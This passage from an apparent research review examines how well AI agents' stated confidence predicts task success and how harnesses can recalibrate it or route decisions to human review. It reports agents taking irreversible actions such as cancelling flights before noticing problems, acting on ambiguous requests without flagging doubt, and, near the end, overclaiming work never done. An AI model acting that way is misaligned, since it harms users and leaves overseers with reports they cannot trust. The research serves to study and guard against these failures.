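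Claude Sonnet 5's estimates of its own scores were much less biased than the Qwen models'. On the three tasks where the specialist was worth using, Sonnet 5 underestimated its score by 0.016 on average, while the largest Qwen model overestimated by 0.092. An average near zero can hide large errors in both directions, and it doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 gave lower estimates for the runs that had gone badly. This result is still the best sign so far that newer agents are less biased, although GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was far too optimistic about the open conjectures in geometry.

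## Confidence in a step and success in the whole task

Agents are very optimistic when asked about whole tasks, but calculating the chance of success from their confidence in single steps can also be inaccurate, even if every rating is perfectly calibrated, because the success of one step may depend on the success of another. If an agent rates each of forty steps at 98%, multiplying the ratings gives 45%, but the true chance may be very different.

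### Why step ratings don't multiply

Lin and colleagues prove this with an agent that has to get two steps right, where one coin toss decides both. Suppose both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. Each step then succeeds half the time, so a rating of 50% for each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the ratings gives 25%, but the agent completes the task 50% of the time. If instead step 1 succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the ratings are still calibrated and their product is still 25%, but the agent never completes the task.

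In general, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the success rates of the two steps, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their outcomes. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the outcome of step $k$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$, and

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

For the coin, both standard deviations are 0.5, so the chance that both steps succeed is 0.25 + 0.25$\rho$. This is 50% when the correlation $\rho$ is 1 and zero when $\rho$ is −1. Multiplying the two steps' probabilities gives the correct chance only when $\rho$ is zero.

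Multiplying the ratings of two highly rated steps gives only a small error. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the product is 81%, and the true chance that both succeed must be between 80% and 90%. With forty steps that each succeed 98% of the time, the chance that all of them succeed could be as low as 20%, if no run contains more than one failure, or as high as 98%, if all the failures fall in the same runs.

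There is a correct way to multiply. Let $q_k$ be the chance that step $k$ succeeds given that all earlier steps have succeeded. The chance of completing $T$ steps is then exactly

$$R = q_1\, q_2 \cdots q_T$$

For the coin, this gives 0.5 × 1 in one case and 0.5 × 0 in the other. An ordinary calibrated rating differs from $q_k$ because it also covers runs that have already gone wrong unnoticed.

Overconfidence can distort the product of an agent's step ratings far more than dependence between steps does. Lin and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer chains of four unrelated questions, where success meant getting all four right. On school maths problems in a shared conversation, the model got 78% of single questions and 42% of whole chains right. Multiplying the actual success rates for single questions, which treats them as independent, gives 37%, 5 points below the actual rate for whole chains.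 Multiplying the model's own ratings gives 84%, which is 42 points too high.

The links were stronger in ALFWorld's household tasks, where each step builds on the last. Lin and colleagues counted a step as a success if it didn't take the agent further from the goal, as measured by a planner that comes with the benchmark. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives 49%, but 62% of runs had no error up to that point. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The multiplied figures were too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

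### Errors that the agent repairs

The coin example and both formulas assume that one failed step ruins the task, but agents often recover from a failed step. If the agent fixing the login page makes an edit that fails a test, it can correct the edit at the next step and still complete the task.

One could instead call a step successful if the task can still succeed after it. The failed edit then counts as a success, and the agent completes the task exactly when every step succeeds. In the coin example where the two steps need opposite sides, the task cannot succeed from the start, so the calibrated rating for step 1 is now zero instead of 50%.

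Lin and colleagues point out that this definition makes rating a step as hard as forecasting the whole task, because nobody can observe during a run whether a successful continuation still exists. They also write that the definition removes the problem with multiplying, but this seems to be only half true. When both steps succeed if the same coin flip lands heads, a rating of 50% for each is still calibrated, and the product is still 25% instead of 50%. If the task can still succeed after step 2, step 1 can't have ruined it, so the second rating already includes the risk from step 1, and multiplying counts that risk twice. With this definition, a harness should use only the latest rating.

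In the ALFWorld runs, the agent often recovered from its first error but rarely went on to complete the task. It got back to its earlier distance from the goal in about 60% of runs, but completed the task in only 10% of them with Qwen3.5-9B and 8% with Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, since the agent used its remaining steps to recover from the error.

### Forecasting the whole task at every step

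A harness can avoid combining step ratings by asking at every step how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues propose grading these forecasts with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the ordinary ECE formula, but each forecast made during a run counts as one case, and the outcome is whether the whole task succeeded. A run with 20 forecasts therefore contributes 20 cases with the same outcome.

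Pooling all steps has a serious weakness, because forecasts that are too low early on can cancel forecasts that are too high later. Lin and colleagues therefore also compute a separate gap for each step $t$:

$$g(t) = \text{average forecast at step } t \;-\; \text{success rate of the runs that reach step } t$$

One test used 300 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Qwen2.5-32B could take up to six steps on each question, and at each step it predicted whether its final answer would be right.

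| Step | Runs that reach it | Average forecast | Success rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 49% | 66% | −17 |
| 2 | 299 | 63% | 66% | −3 |
| 3 | 256 | 84% | 68% | +16 |
| 4 | 55 | 62% | 35% | +28 |
| 5 | 29 | 56% | 28% | +28 |
| 6 | 15 | 45% | 13% | +32 |

The pooled error was 0.125, which does not show the change from clear underconfidence to severe overconfidence. A single correction fitted on all steps together reduced the pooled error to 0.028, but the forecasts at steps 4 to 6 were still 26 to 41 points too high. Few runs got that far, so these steps had little weight in the average. A warning would be most useful at these steps, since most of the runs still going at that point fail.

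Runs that drag on tend to fail, so the number of steps taken so far can be used to forecast failure. Lin and colleagues compared the agent's forecasts with those of a simple model that used only this number. Matsnev had found that total run length predicted failure on household tasks. Unlike total length, the current step number is available to a harness during the run.

| Tasks and model | AUROC of agent's forecast | AUROC of step number | Pooled error of agent's forecast | Pooled error of step number |
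|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The calibration comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers fitted the step-number model on other runs while the agent had no such help. But fitting can't explain the difference in AUROC on ALFWorld, where counting steps predicted failure much better than asking the agent. On HotpotQA, neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

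Llama's AUROC of 0.29 is much worse than guessing, so a harness would have done better to reverse the model's forecasts. The average forecast rose from about 62% in the first ten steps to more than 83% in the last ten, when nearly all the remaining runs were failing. This probably explains most of the low AUROC, which pools forecasts from all steps and so compares early ones from runs that succeeded with late ones from runs that failed.

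In one test, the agent's forecasts ranked runs significantly better than the step number did. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same HotpotQA questions in 2.7 steps on average, so the step number hardly varied and had an AUROC of 0.495. Gemini's forecasts were still about 25 points too high early on and 61 points too high at the end, though the last figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Late overconfidence appeared with all four combinations of model and task. The more informative signal depended on the task, so a developer has to test both.

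A model can also be overconfident about a whole task while being underconfident about its individual steps. Late in the ALFWorld runs, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts of task success were 42 points too high, while its confidence in single steps was 31 points too low.

### "Last Step Matters"

Li and colleagues tested how early an agent's confidence ratings become useful in web research tasks, which take many more steps than HotpotQA. They used five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The agents answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, 289 from its Chinese version and 157 text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with eight runs per question and up to 80 tool calls per run. With every tool call, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

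The researchers took the runs with at least 11 steps, divided each one into tenths and used AUROC to measure how well the latest rating at each point predicted the final outcome. At the end of the run, the AUROC averaged 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. It was 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps. Scores based on token probabilities predicted the outcome less well throughout.

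Using the lowest rating so far instead of the latest one raised the AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62. Classifiers that combined the rating with four token-probability scores did no better than the rating alone.

Early prediction would be even harder in a harness, because the halfway point of a run can't be identified while the run is still going. The researchers could identify it only because they had the complete records.

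The main prompt asked only whether the next search would be useful, and a useful search can belong to a run that ends with the wrong answer. To check whether this wording made the early ratings weak predictors, the researchers also asked Qwen3.5-122B about the final answer on both versions of BrowseComp, either before each tool call or in a separate call. The ratings still predicted little until close to the end of the run.

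The wording does matter for the bias that Li and colleagues report. Halfway through a run, the average rating was 77%, but only 31% of runs went on to succeed. A 77% chance that a search will be useful is compatible with a 31% chance of answering the question, so the 46-point gap may not all be overconfidence.

### Path switching

Li and colleagues say early confidence ratings are weak predictors of success because of path switching, where an agent gives up one line of search and starts another. A rating for the abandoned line then has little to do with the final answer.

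In one of their examples, the agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, rating its confidence at 70% and then 65%. It then searched for the headmasters of Nobel laureates, at 60%, and finally combined the two clues, at 55%. The combined search led to the right answer, Francis L. Bartels, and the ratings rose to 95%. A harness that interrupted the agent whenever its confidence fell below 60% would have stopped it at the search that led to the answer.

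To count switches, the researchers searched the records for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". In 200 runs that they had also labelled by hand, the search found 76% of the switches, with almost no false alarms. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run.

Ratings became much more informative after the last switch. On BrowseComp with GLM-4.7, the AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the switch to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. Question difficulty therefore can't fully explain the change. Final ratings were 15 points higher than the average over the first 70% of the run in runs that succeeded, and 6 points lower in runs that failed.

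But the steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has gathered more evidence. Its ratings might improve for that reason even if it never changed direction, and comparing questions of similar difficulty doesn't rule this out. A harness also can't determine during a run whether a switch will be the last.

### Better midway ratings on coding tasks

A coding agent can't change direction as freely, because later steps have to work with the files it has altered. Li and colleagues therefore expected its early ratings to be more informative, and tested this on the 89 command-line tasks of TerminalBench 2.0. The table shows the AUROC of the ratings at different points in a run.

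| Model | Tasks | 20% | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Coding | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Coding | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.7 | Coding | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

All three models gave better midway ratings on the coding tasks, with a halfway AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78. The agents also switched direction less on these tasks, about twice per run. But on Humanity's Last Exam they switched even less, 1.3 times per run, and midway ratings were weak there too, so switching direction can't fully explain weak midway ratings.

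It is also unclear how far the coding result generalizes. Kaddour and colleagues found that midway ratings were close to chance on larger software changes, though those ratings came from a separate agent reading unfinished work. In Barkan and colleagues' study, Claude agents' late ratings were less informative than their early ones. Some of the difference may come from the mix of tasks. If a benchmark contains both very easy and very hard tasks, an agent can get a good AUROC by recognizing the hard ones, without noticing when a particular attempt is going wrong. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports this pattern in an agent whose ratings were trained on final outcomes. The agent recognized from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task.

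Signals other than the agent's own rating may also give early warning of failure. GLM-5.1, the separate monitor that looked for repeated failed searches, did better than GLM-4.7's ratings at every point measured before the end. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) used a simple statistical model to predict failure after a single tool call, in tests where some tools returned unreliable results. The model's inputs included how many words the question, the query and the result had in common.

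### Restarting compared with interrupting

If ratings are informative only at the end, a harness should do better by restarting after a doubtful answer than by interrupting a doubtful step. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing AUQ, which reflects on steps with low ratings, with BrowseConf-Neg, which starts again after a low final rating and treats the previous answer as probably wrong. The threshold was 80% for AUQ and 90% for BrowseConf-Neg, which could make up to ten attempts. To compare the methods at equal effort, they counted all steps, including AUQ's reflections and BrowseConf-Neg's repeated attempts.

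Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps with both models tested and on all three benchmarks. Its accuracy also kept rising with each further attempt.

The quality of the warnings probably accounts for part of this. Halfway through a run, flagging ratings below 80% identified 62% of the failures, and 68% of the flagged runs failed. Flagging runs at random would have been right 62% of the time. At the end of a run, the same threshold identified only 46% of the failures, but 95% of the flagged runs were failures.

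However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the check's timing. A new attempt brings in new search results, while with AUQ the agent mostly reconsiders information it already has. BrowseConf-Neg might therefore have done better even if the two methods' confidence ratings were equally good. This matters less to someone choosing between them for web research, who mainly needs to know which one performs better.

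### When the end is too late

When an agent's actions have lasting effects, a low confidence rating at the end of the task can help people notice a mistake, but it comes too late to prevent it. Lin and colleagues describe choosing how long to wait as a stopping problem, in which waiting brings more evidence but the agent may take an irreversible action in the meantime.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one with a reason to refuse or ask first. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. The models might have given a suitably low confidence rating at the end, but the traveller would still have had no flight. The models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They held back in 58.5% of the cases where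 they should have, compared with 61.8% when the task was only to report information.

Li and colleagues compared every rating with the outcome of the whole task, so their results don't show whether ratings can be used to catch such an action in time. Before a payment, the harness needs a rating of whether that payment is right, and an agent may be better or worse at judging this than at predicting the outcome of the task. The ALFWorld runs are discouraging. The agents' average confidence in the first error of a run was 86% with Qwen3.5-9B and 84% with Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's confidence in its steps was around 84% in general, so its ratings hardly distinguished first errors from other steps. Both models are small, though, and larger ones may do better.

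Some errors can't be caught by any confidence rating given at the time of the decision. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's reservation when two reservations matched the name. If the search returns only the first match and gives no hint of another, the agent sees one reservation whether there are one or two, so its confidence can't reflect the difference. In such runs, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra went ahead with the request 93% to 100% of the time.

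Changing the search tool helped much more. When the search showed one reservation but said there were two, those three models always looked up the second and never cancelled either. The 36 older agents still went ahead in 54% of runs, but in only 20% when the search listed both reservations. Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the older agents a way to undo the action. Some agents that had held back then acted more often, and most told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the runs in which they acted, so mistakes would often not have been undone.

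A harness can identify risky actions by the type of tool instead of waiting for the agent to express doubt. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 agent tools into five classes by how reversible their effects are. It puts 333 tools, mostly for reading data, in the safest class and 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI model's help, only half stayed the same, and most of the others moved to a less reversible class. The right class can also depend on what happens later. For example, restoring a saved copy of a file undoes the agent's edit, but it also deletes anything a colleague has added since.

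The harness can then apply a stricter rule to those tools, with or without a confidence rating. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested such a rule on agents that users had falsely accused of a mistake. The harness blocked deletions and reversals of finished work until the agent cited new evidence or the user confirmed a second time. The rule cut damaging overcorrection by about 72% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3.

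Sometimes the harness can also move the irreversible action to the end. A travel agent could find the new seat first and cancel the old flight last, so that it gives its most informative rating while the traveller still has a ticket. This isn't possible when later steps need the result of the action, as when an agent has to pay for a database before searching it.

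## Whether the bias defeats the check, and what correction recovers

The measurements of overconfidence suggest an argument against confidence checks:

1. Agents' confidence ratings are biased, usually upwards.
2. The harness reads a rating as a probability and compares it with a fixed threshold.
3. Nobody can remove the bias cheaply.
4. The check therefore lets wrong decisions through, and fails.

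The ratings are biased in most tests, often by 30 points or more for whole tasks, although a few newer models show almost no bias on some questions. A harness that takes biased ratings at face value can do worse than one with no check. A developer who can find out how past decisions turned out can often remove the bias with little effort. Ratings that hardly differ between right and wrong decisions are a more serious problem, because rescaling them can't add the missing information.

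### Biased ratings at $50 an error

In the earlier example, an error costs $50, a review costs $5 and 20% of decisions are wrong. The agent gives 75% of decisions a high rating, and 6% of those are wrong. It gives the rest a low rating, and 62% of those are wrong. Reviewing only the low-rated decisions costs $3.50 per decision on average, including the cost of missed errors, while reviewing everything costs $5.

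If every high rating is 97% and every low one is 92%, the average rating is about 96%, which is 16 points above the success rate. Most of this bias comes from the low ratings, which are 54 points too high, while the high ones are only 3 points too high.

| Stated confidence | Rule | Decisions reviewed | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% or 92% | Review below 90% | None | $10.00 |
| 97% or 92% | Review below 95% | 25% | $3.50 |
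| Always 95% | Review below 90% | None | $10.00 |
| Always 95%, corrected to 80% | Review below 90% | All | $5.00 |

With these costs, the harness should review any decision with less than a 90% chance of being right. Both ratings are above 90%, so it reviews nothing, which costs twice as much as reviewing everything. Raising the threshold to 95% lowers the cost to $3.50, the same as with unbiased ratings.

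If the agent always states 95%, the harness can only use past outcomes to correct that figure to 80%, the share of decisions that were actually right. It then reviews every decision, which stops the losses but makes the check useless. The harness might still do better by correcting the figure separately for file edits and database queries, if most of the errors are in queries. But that improvement would come from the type of action, which the harness can identify without asking the agent how confident it is.

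Some harnesses already don't depend on the ratings being accurate probabilities. BrowseConf sets its threshold using past outcomes, and a harness with a fixed number of reviews needs only the order of the ratings.

### How recalibration works

Recalibration uses past decisions with known outcomes to convert ratings into better probabilities. A common method, Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters. It turns a rating $c$ into log-odds, stretches and shifts them, and turns the result back into a probability:

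$$\hat c = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(c) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The fitting procedure picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the past outcomes most likely. In the example, they are about 3.14 and −8.15, which turn 97% into 94% and 92% into 38%.

Temperature scaling is a simpler version with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. It can move ratings towards or away from 50%, but never across it, so it can't turn 92% into 38%. In the example, the best fit has a $T$ of about 2 and gives corrected ratings of 85% and 77%. Both are below 90%, so the harness would review everything and the check would provide no benefit.

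Shen (2026) encountered this limit repeatedly in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. Shen had eleven small open models answer two sets of multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Shen then fitted corrections on 200 questions from each set. Gemma 3 1B got only 25.5% of the school science questions right, with a calibration error of 0.687. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030.

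Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It starts with the success rate at each rating. Wherever a higher rating has a lower success rate than the one below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined success rate. It continues until the success rate never falls as the ratings rise. Merging can destroy useful distinctions. In Shen's tests, it reduced about 20 distinct ratings to about 5 on average, and to a single one in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept them all distinct.

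Shen also proves that a correction that preserves the order of the ratings is equivalent to moving the threshold. If $c$ is the original rating, $g$ the correction and $\tau$ the threshold, then $g(c) \ge \tau$ exactly when $c \ge g^{-1}(\tau)$. In the example, a 90% threshold on the Platt-scaled ratings selects the same decisions as a threshold of about 96% on the original ones. The correction also leaves AUROC unchanged. Gemma's was 0.516, so its corrected ratings are calibrated but almost useless for choosing which answers to review.

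When there are outcomes to learn from, removing the bias this way can work better than changing the model. Zhao and colleagues reduced overconfidence by altering the output of a model's internal components. They also tried the standard corrections, fitting them on half of the questions and testing them on the other half. On one set of questions, Platt scaling cut Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error from 0.568 to 0.008, while the best internal adjustment reduced it to 0.018. Platt scaling also did better in their other three comparisons.

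### How many outcomes a correction needs

Correction can help with only a few dozen outcomes. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) corrected token-based scores on maths questions and found substantial improvements with 50 labelled examples, though two of its datasets needed more for stable results. Isotonic regression often reduced the error most. But *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that isotonic regression tends to overfit, or pick up chance patterns in the data, on software benchmarks of the usual size. Platt scaling is probably safer for a developer with only a few hundred outcomes.

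In the running example, about five of 20 past decisions would have a rating of 92%, and about three of those five would be wrong. If the real error rate at that rating were 10%, three or more errors out of five would occur less than 1% of the time. The harness can therefore detect quickly that decisions rated 92% are often wrong.

Showing that a 97% rating is a good sign takes longer. With six errors in 100 such decisions, the real error rate could still plausibly be above 10%. Twelve errors in 200 would rule that out with 95% confidence. Since a quarter of the ratings are low, collecting 200 high ones takes about 270 decisions.

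Shen used a similar calculation to find thresholds that keep the error rate below a limit with 95% confidence. With 200 labelled questions, it found a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task at a limit of 20% errors, and for none at 10%. In two of the three, the model was already right about 90% of the time and the threshold accepted nearly every answer, so the ratings contributed little. The third was Qwen2.5-14B on questions that invite common misconceptions, where accepting only the 44% of answers with the highest ratings cut the error rate from 21.5% to 14.2%.

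Establishing the outcomes of 200 decisions would cost $1,000 at $5 per review. A harness that already reviews every decision can avoid this extra cost by recording the agent's ratings alongside the review results, then switching to the check once it has enough data. This assumes that a review can settle whether a decision was right, which is often difficult for single steps.

Once the check is running, nobody reviews high-rated decisions, so the harness stops collecting data on them. Reviewing a random 5% of them fixes this. In the example, each of these reviews costs $5 and prevents $3 of losses on average, so the sample adds only 7.5 cents to the average cost of a decision.

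Even without outcome data, a developer can remove part of the bias by presenting the answer as the user's when asking the model to rate it, because models give higher ratings to answers that appear to be their own.

### When the work changes

A correction fitted on past decisions can fail when the tasks become harder. Suppose the agent moves to a more complicated codebase, where decisions rated 97% are right only 80% of the time. The old correction still turns 97% into 94%, so the harness runs those decisions without review. The average cost rises to $8.75 per decision, above the $5 cost of reviewing every decision.

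The right correction can depend heavily on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of Shen's models, the best temperature was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on the questions about misconceptions. The first changes a rating of 92% to about 93%, and the second changes it to 57%. The median rating was between 80% and 100% for every combination of model and task, so the ratings didn't fall enough when the questions got harder. The right correction can also change within a task. Lin and colleagues found that a single correction for all steps left the late forecasts far too high.

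A correction for stated confidence could also fail when a developer switches models. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) offers indirect evidence. It tested a predictor that is separate from the agent and doesn't use stated confidence, but reads an unfinished coding run and estimates whether it will succeed. On agents absent from its training data, the predictor's calibration errors typically differed little between agents, by a median of 1.8 points for predicted successes and 3.9 for predicted failures. But it persistently overestimated GPT-5 mini's chance of success by about 14 points and Claude Opus 4.6's chance of failure by about 11, even after an adjustment for how often each agent succeeded overall. Cao couldn't establish the same pattern on a second benchmark.

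New tools might change the bias too, as web search and code tools did for the small model that Xuan and colleagues tested.

After a change to the model, the tools or the type of task, the order of the ratings often remains more reliable than the numbers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that Li and Yang could therefore recover most of the calibration with 50 labelled examples from the new setting. A developer can refit the correction in the same way. Until enough new outcomes are available, the safe choice in the example is to review everything.

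### Adding information instead of rescaling

Three methods from 2026 go beyond rescaling a single rating. Holistic Trajectory Calibration, from *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), uses the token probabilities from an entire run. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a model splits the question of success into smaller claims and rates each one. The method in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* rewards an agent during training for predicting how its attempts will end.

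| | Holistic Trajectory Calibration | Confidence Reasoning Graphs | Training against the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires | Token probabilities and labelled runs | A model to build and rate the graph | Access to the agent's weights |
| Extra cost per run | Almost none | $0.04 to $0.07 | A short rating at each step |
| Calibration error before | 0.12 to 0.66 | 0.18 to 0.49 | 0.42 (live) |
| Calibration error after | 0.03 to 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.12 (live) |
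| AUROC before | 0.59 to 0.66 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.58 (recorded runs) |
| AUROC after | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.65 | 0.68 to 0.85 (recorded runs) |

Each method was tested on different tasks, so the columns aren't comparable. All three greatly reduced the calibration error, but improved the ranking less consistently.

**Holistic Trajectory Calibration** computes 48 numbers from a run, covering how the token probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, what they are at the first and last steps, and how long the run is. It then applies the same S-shaped function as Platt scaling to a weighted sum of these numbers. One variant gives most of them a weight of zero to avoid overfitting.

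This variant improved the ranking on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, raising AUROC from 0.593 for stated confidence to 0.706. On Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.656 to 0.031 but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so its main effect there was to remove bias.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu also applied a version trained on one set of tasks to others. Moving from one set of simple factual questions to another worked well. On Humanity's Last Exam, a version trained on multiple-choice questions ranked answers by confidence as well as one trained directly on the exam (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its confidence values were much less accurate, with a calibration error of 0.504 instead of 0.031. A version trained on seven datasets together did better on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that it hadn't seen. Its calibration error was 0.118, slightly better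 than the 0.142 from training on GAIA itself, although its AUROC was lower (0.647 against 0.686).

The calculation takes almost no compute, but it needs labelled runs and token probabilities, which some providers don't expose. The researchers compared it with other trained methods on 100 to 400 labelled runs. At $2.45 per run, as in the 50-step example, 400 runs would cost $980 if the developer had to produce them for this purpose.

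**Confidence Reasoning Graphs** need no labelled runs. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model splits the claim that the agent completed its task into smaller claims that must all be true. For the login bug, these might be that the page rejects empty passwords and that valid passwords still work.
2. It attaches evidence from the trajectory to each claim and labels it as supporting the claim, undermining it, or leaving it unverified.
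3. In a separate call for each claim, a model rates how likely the claim is to be true.
4. The ratings are multiplied to give the chance that the whole task succeeded.

King and colleagues tested this on finished runs from coding tasks, office software tasks and long tasks that require special skills. With Qwen3.8-27B as the rater, the graphs reduced the bias but didn't improve the ranking overall, and on coding tasks AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57. With GPT-5.6 Sol, AUROC rose on all three sets, from 0.50–0.57 to 0.62–0.67, so the graphs added information for that model.

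Much of the reduction in bias probably comes from multiplying the ratings, since every additional claim lowers the result. In one successful run, the claims about the main goal were rated 93% to 96%, but their product was 71%, and claims about data integrity and company policy lowered it to 58%. When the researchers averaged the ratings on office tasks instead, the calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.51, while AUROC improved slightly, from 0.67 to 0.71.

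A simple correction of ordinary ratings recovers most of the same benefit. King and colleagues measured how much a user would gain by accepting or declining each result based on its rating. They averaged this gain over different levels of risk, on a scale where declining everything scores zero.

| Qwen3.8-27B's ratings | Coding | Office software | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 0.27 | −0.57 | −0.33 |
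| Plain rating with temperature scaling | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Graph | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Graph with temperature scaling | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The graphs are therefore most useful to a developer without labelled outcomes, the situation King and colleagues designed them for. A person can also inspect a graph to see why a rating is low. One successful run was rated only 8% because its graph included an invalid entry that the system had rejected, but not the agent's later correction. A reviewer could trace the problem to that entry and overrule the rating.

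In **training against the outcome**, the agent states after each action how likely the whole attempt is to succeed. The reward for each rating is one minus its squared error, so, as with the Brier score, the agent does best on average by reporting the probability it actually believes. In live training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent made six attempts at each household task, and every step in an attempt was labeled with that attempt's outcome.

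The live calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but much of this drop came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average rating dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had almost no calibration error. The ranking also improved somewhat. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest ratings, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent didn't become worse at the tasks.

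The larger gains in AUROC come from training on recorded runs, but a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 and matched or beat the trained ratings in two of the three environments. With the influence of these two factors removed, the trained ratings still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, so the agent had learned something beyond step number and output length. Live training took 2,880 attempts, which would be expensive with a large model.

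### What trained confidence measures

Even a model trained to predict its own accuracy may learn to predict something else. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, had ten small open models estimate, before answering each multiple-choice question, their chance of getting it right. Before training, the models' written estimates had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. Part of this increase may come from a change in method, because the researchers read the trained estimates from the models' internal activations instead of asking for a number.

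They then compared the estimates with each model's consistency, which is high when the model strongly prefers one option. If the model gives option $j$ a probability $p_j$ and there are $M$ options, its consistency is

$$1 + \frac{\sum_j p_j \ln p_j}{\ln M}$$

Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when it is spread evenly. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its chance of answering correctly is 97% if the 97% option is right and 1% if another option is right, but its consistency is 0.88 either way.

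On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical topics missing from its training, they correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). The estimates were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training data, the more closely the estimates followed consistency.

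Yax and colleagues explain this by noting that a model has access to its own beliefs but not to the truth. A false belief held as firmly as a true one may produce the same internal signal. An agent trained to rate its file edits might therefore give well-calibrated ratings for edits, but give ratings for database queries that mainly reflect how strongly it prefers the query.

It is uncertain how far this applies to agents, because the models were small and answered factual questions without reasoning or tools. An agent can discover a mistaken belief by running a test, which these models couldn't do.

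### Confident errors and false reports

Recalibration doesn't catch errors that have the same high rating as correct decisions. In the $50 example, 4.5% of all decisions are wrong but have a rating of 97%. They account for $2.25 of the $3.50 average cost, and the harness can't separate them from correct decisions by moving the threshold. Catching them requires a test, a random review or a rule that sends certain types of action to a person regardless of rating.

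An agent may also report work that it never did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files, such as the code of a billing service. They tested twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 1,140 runs. All the files fitted into each model's context, and a file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

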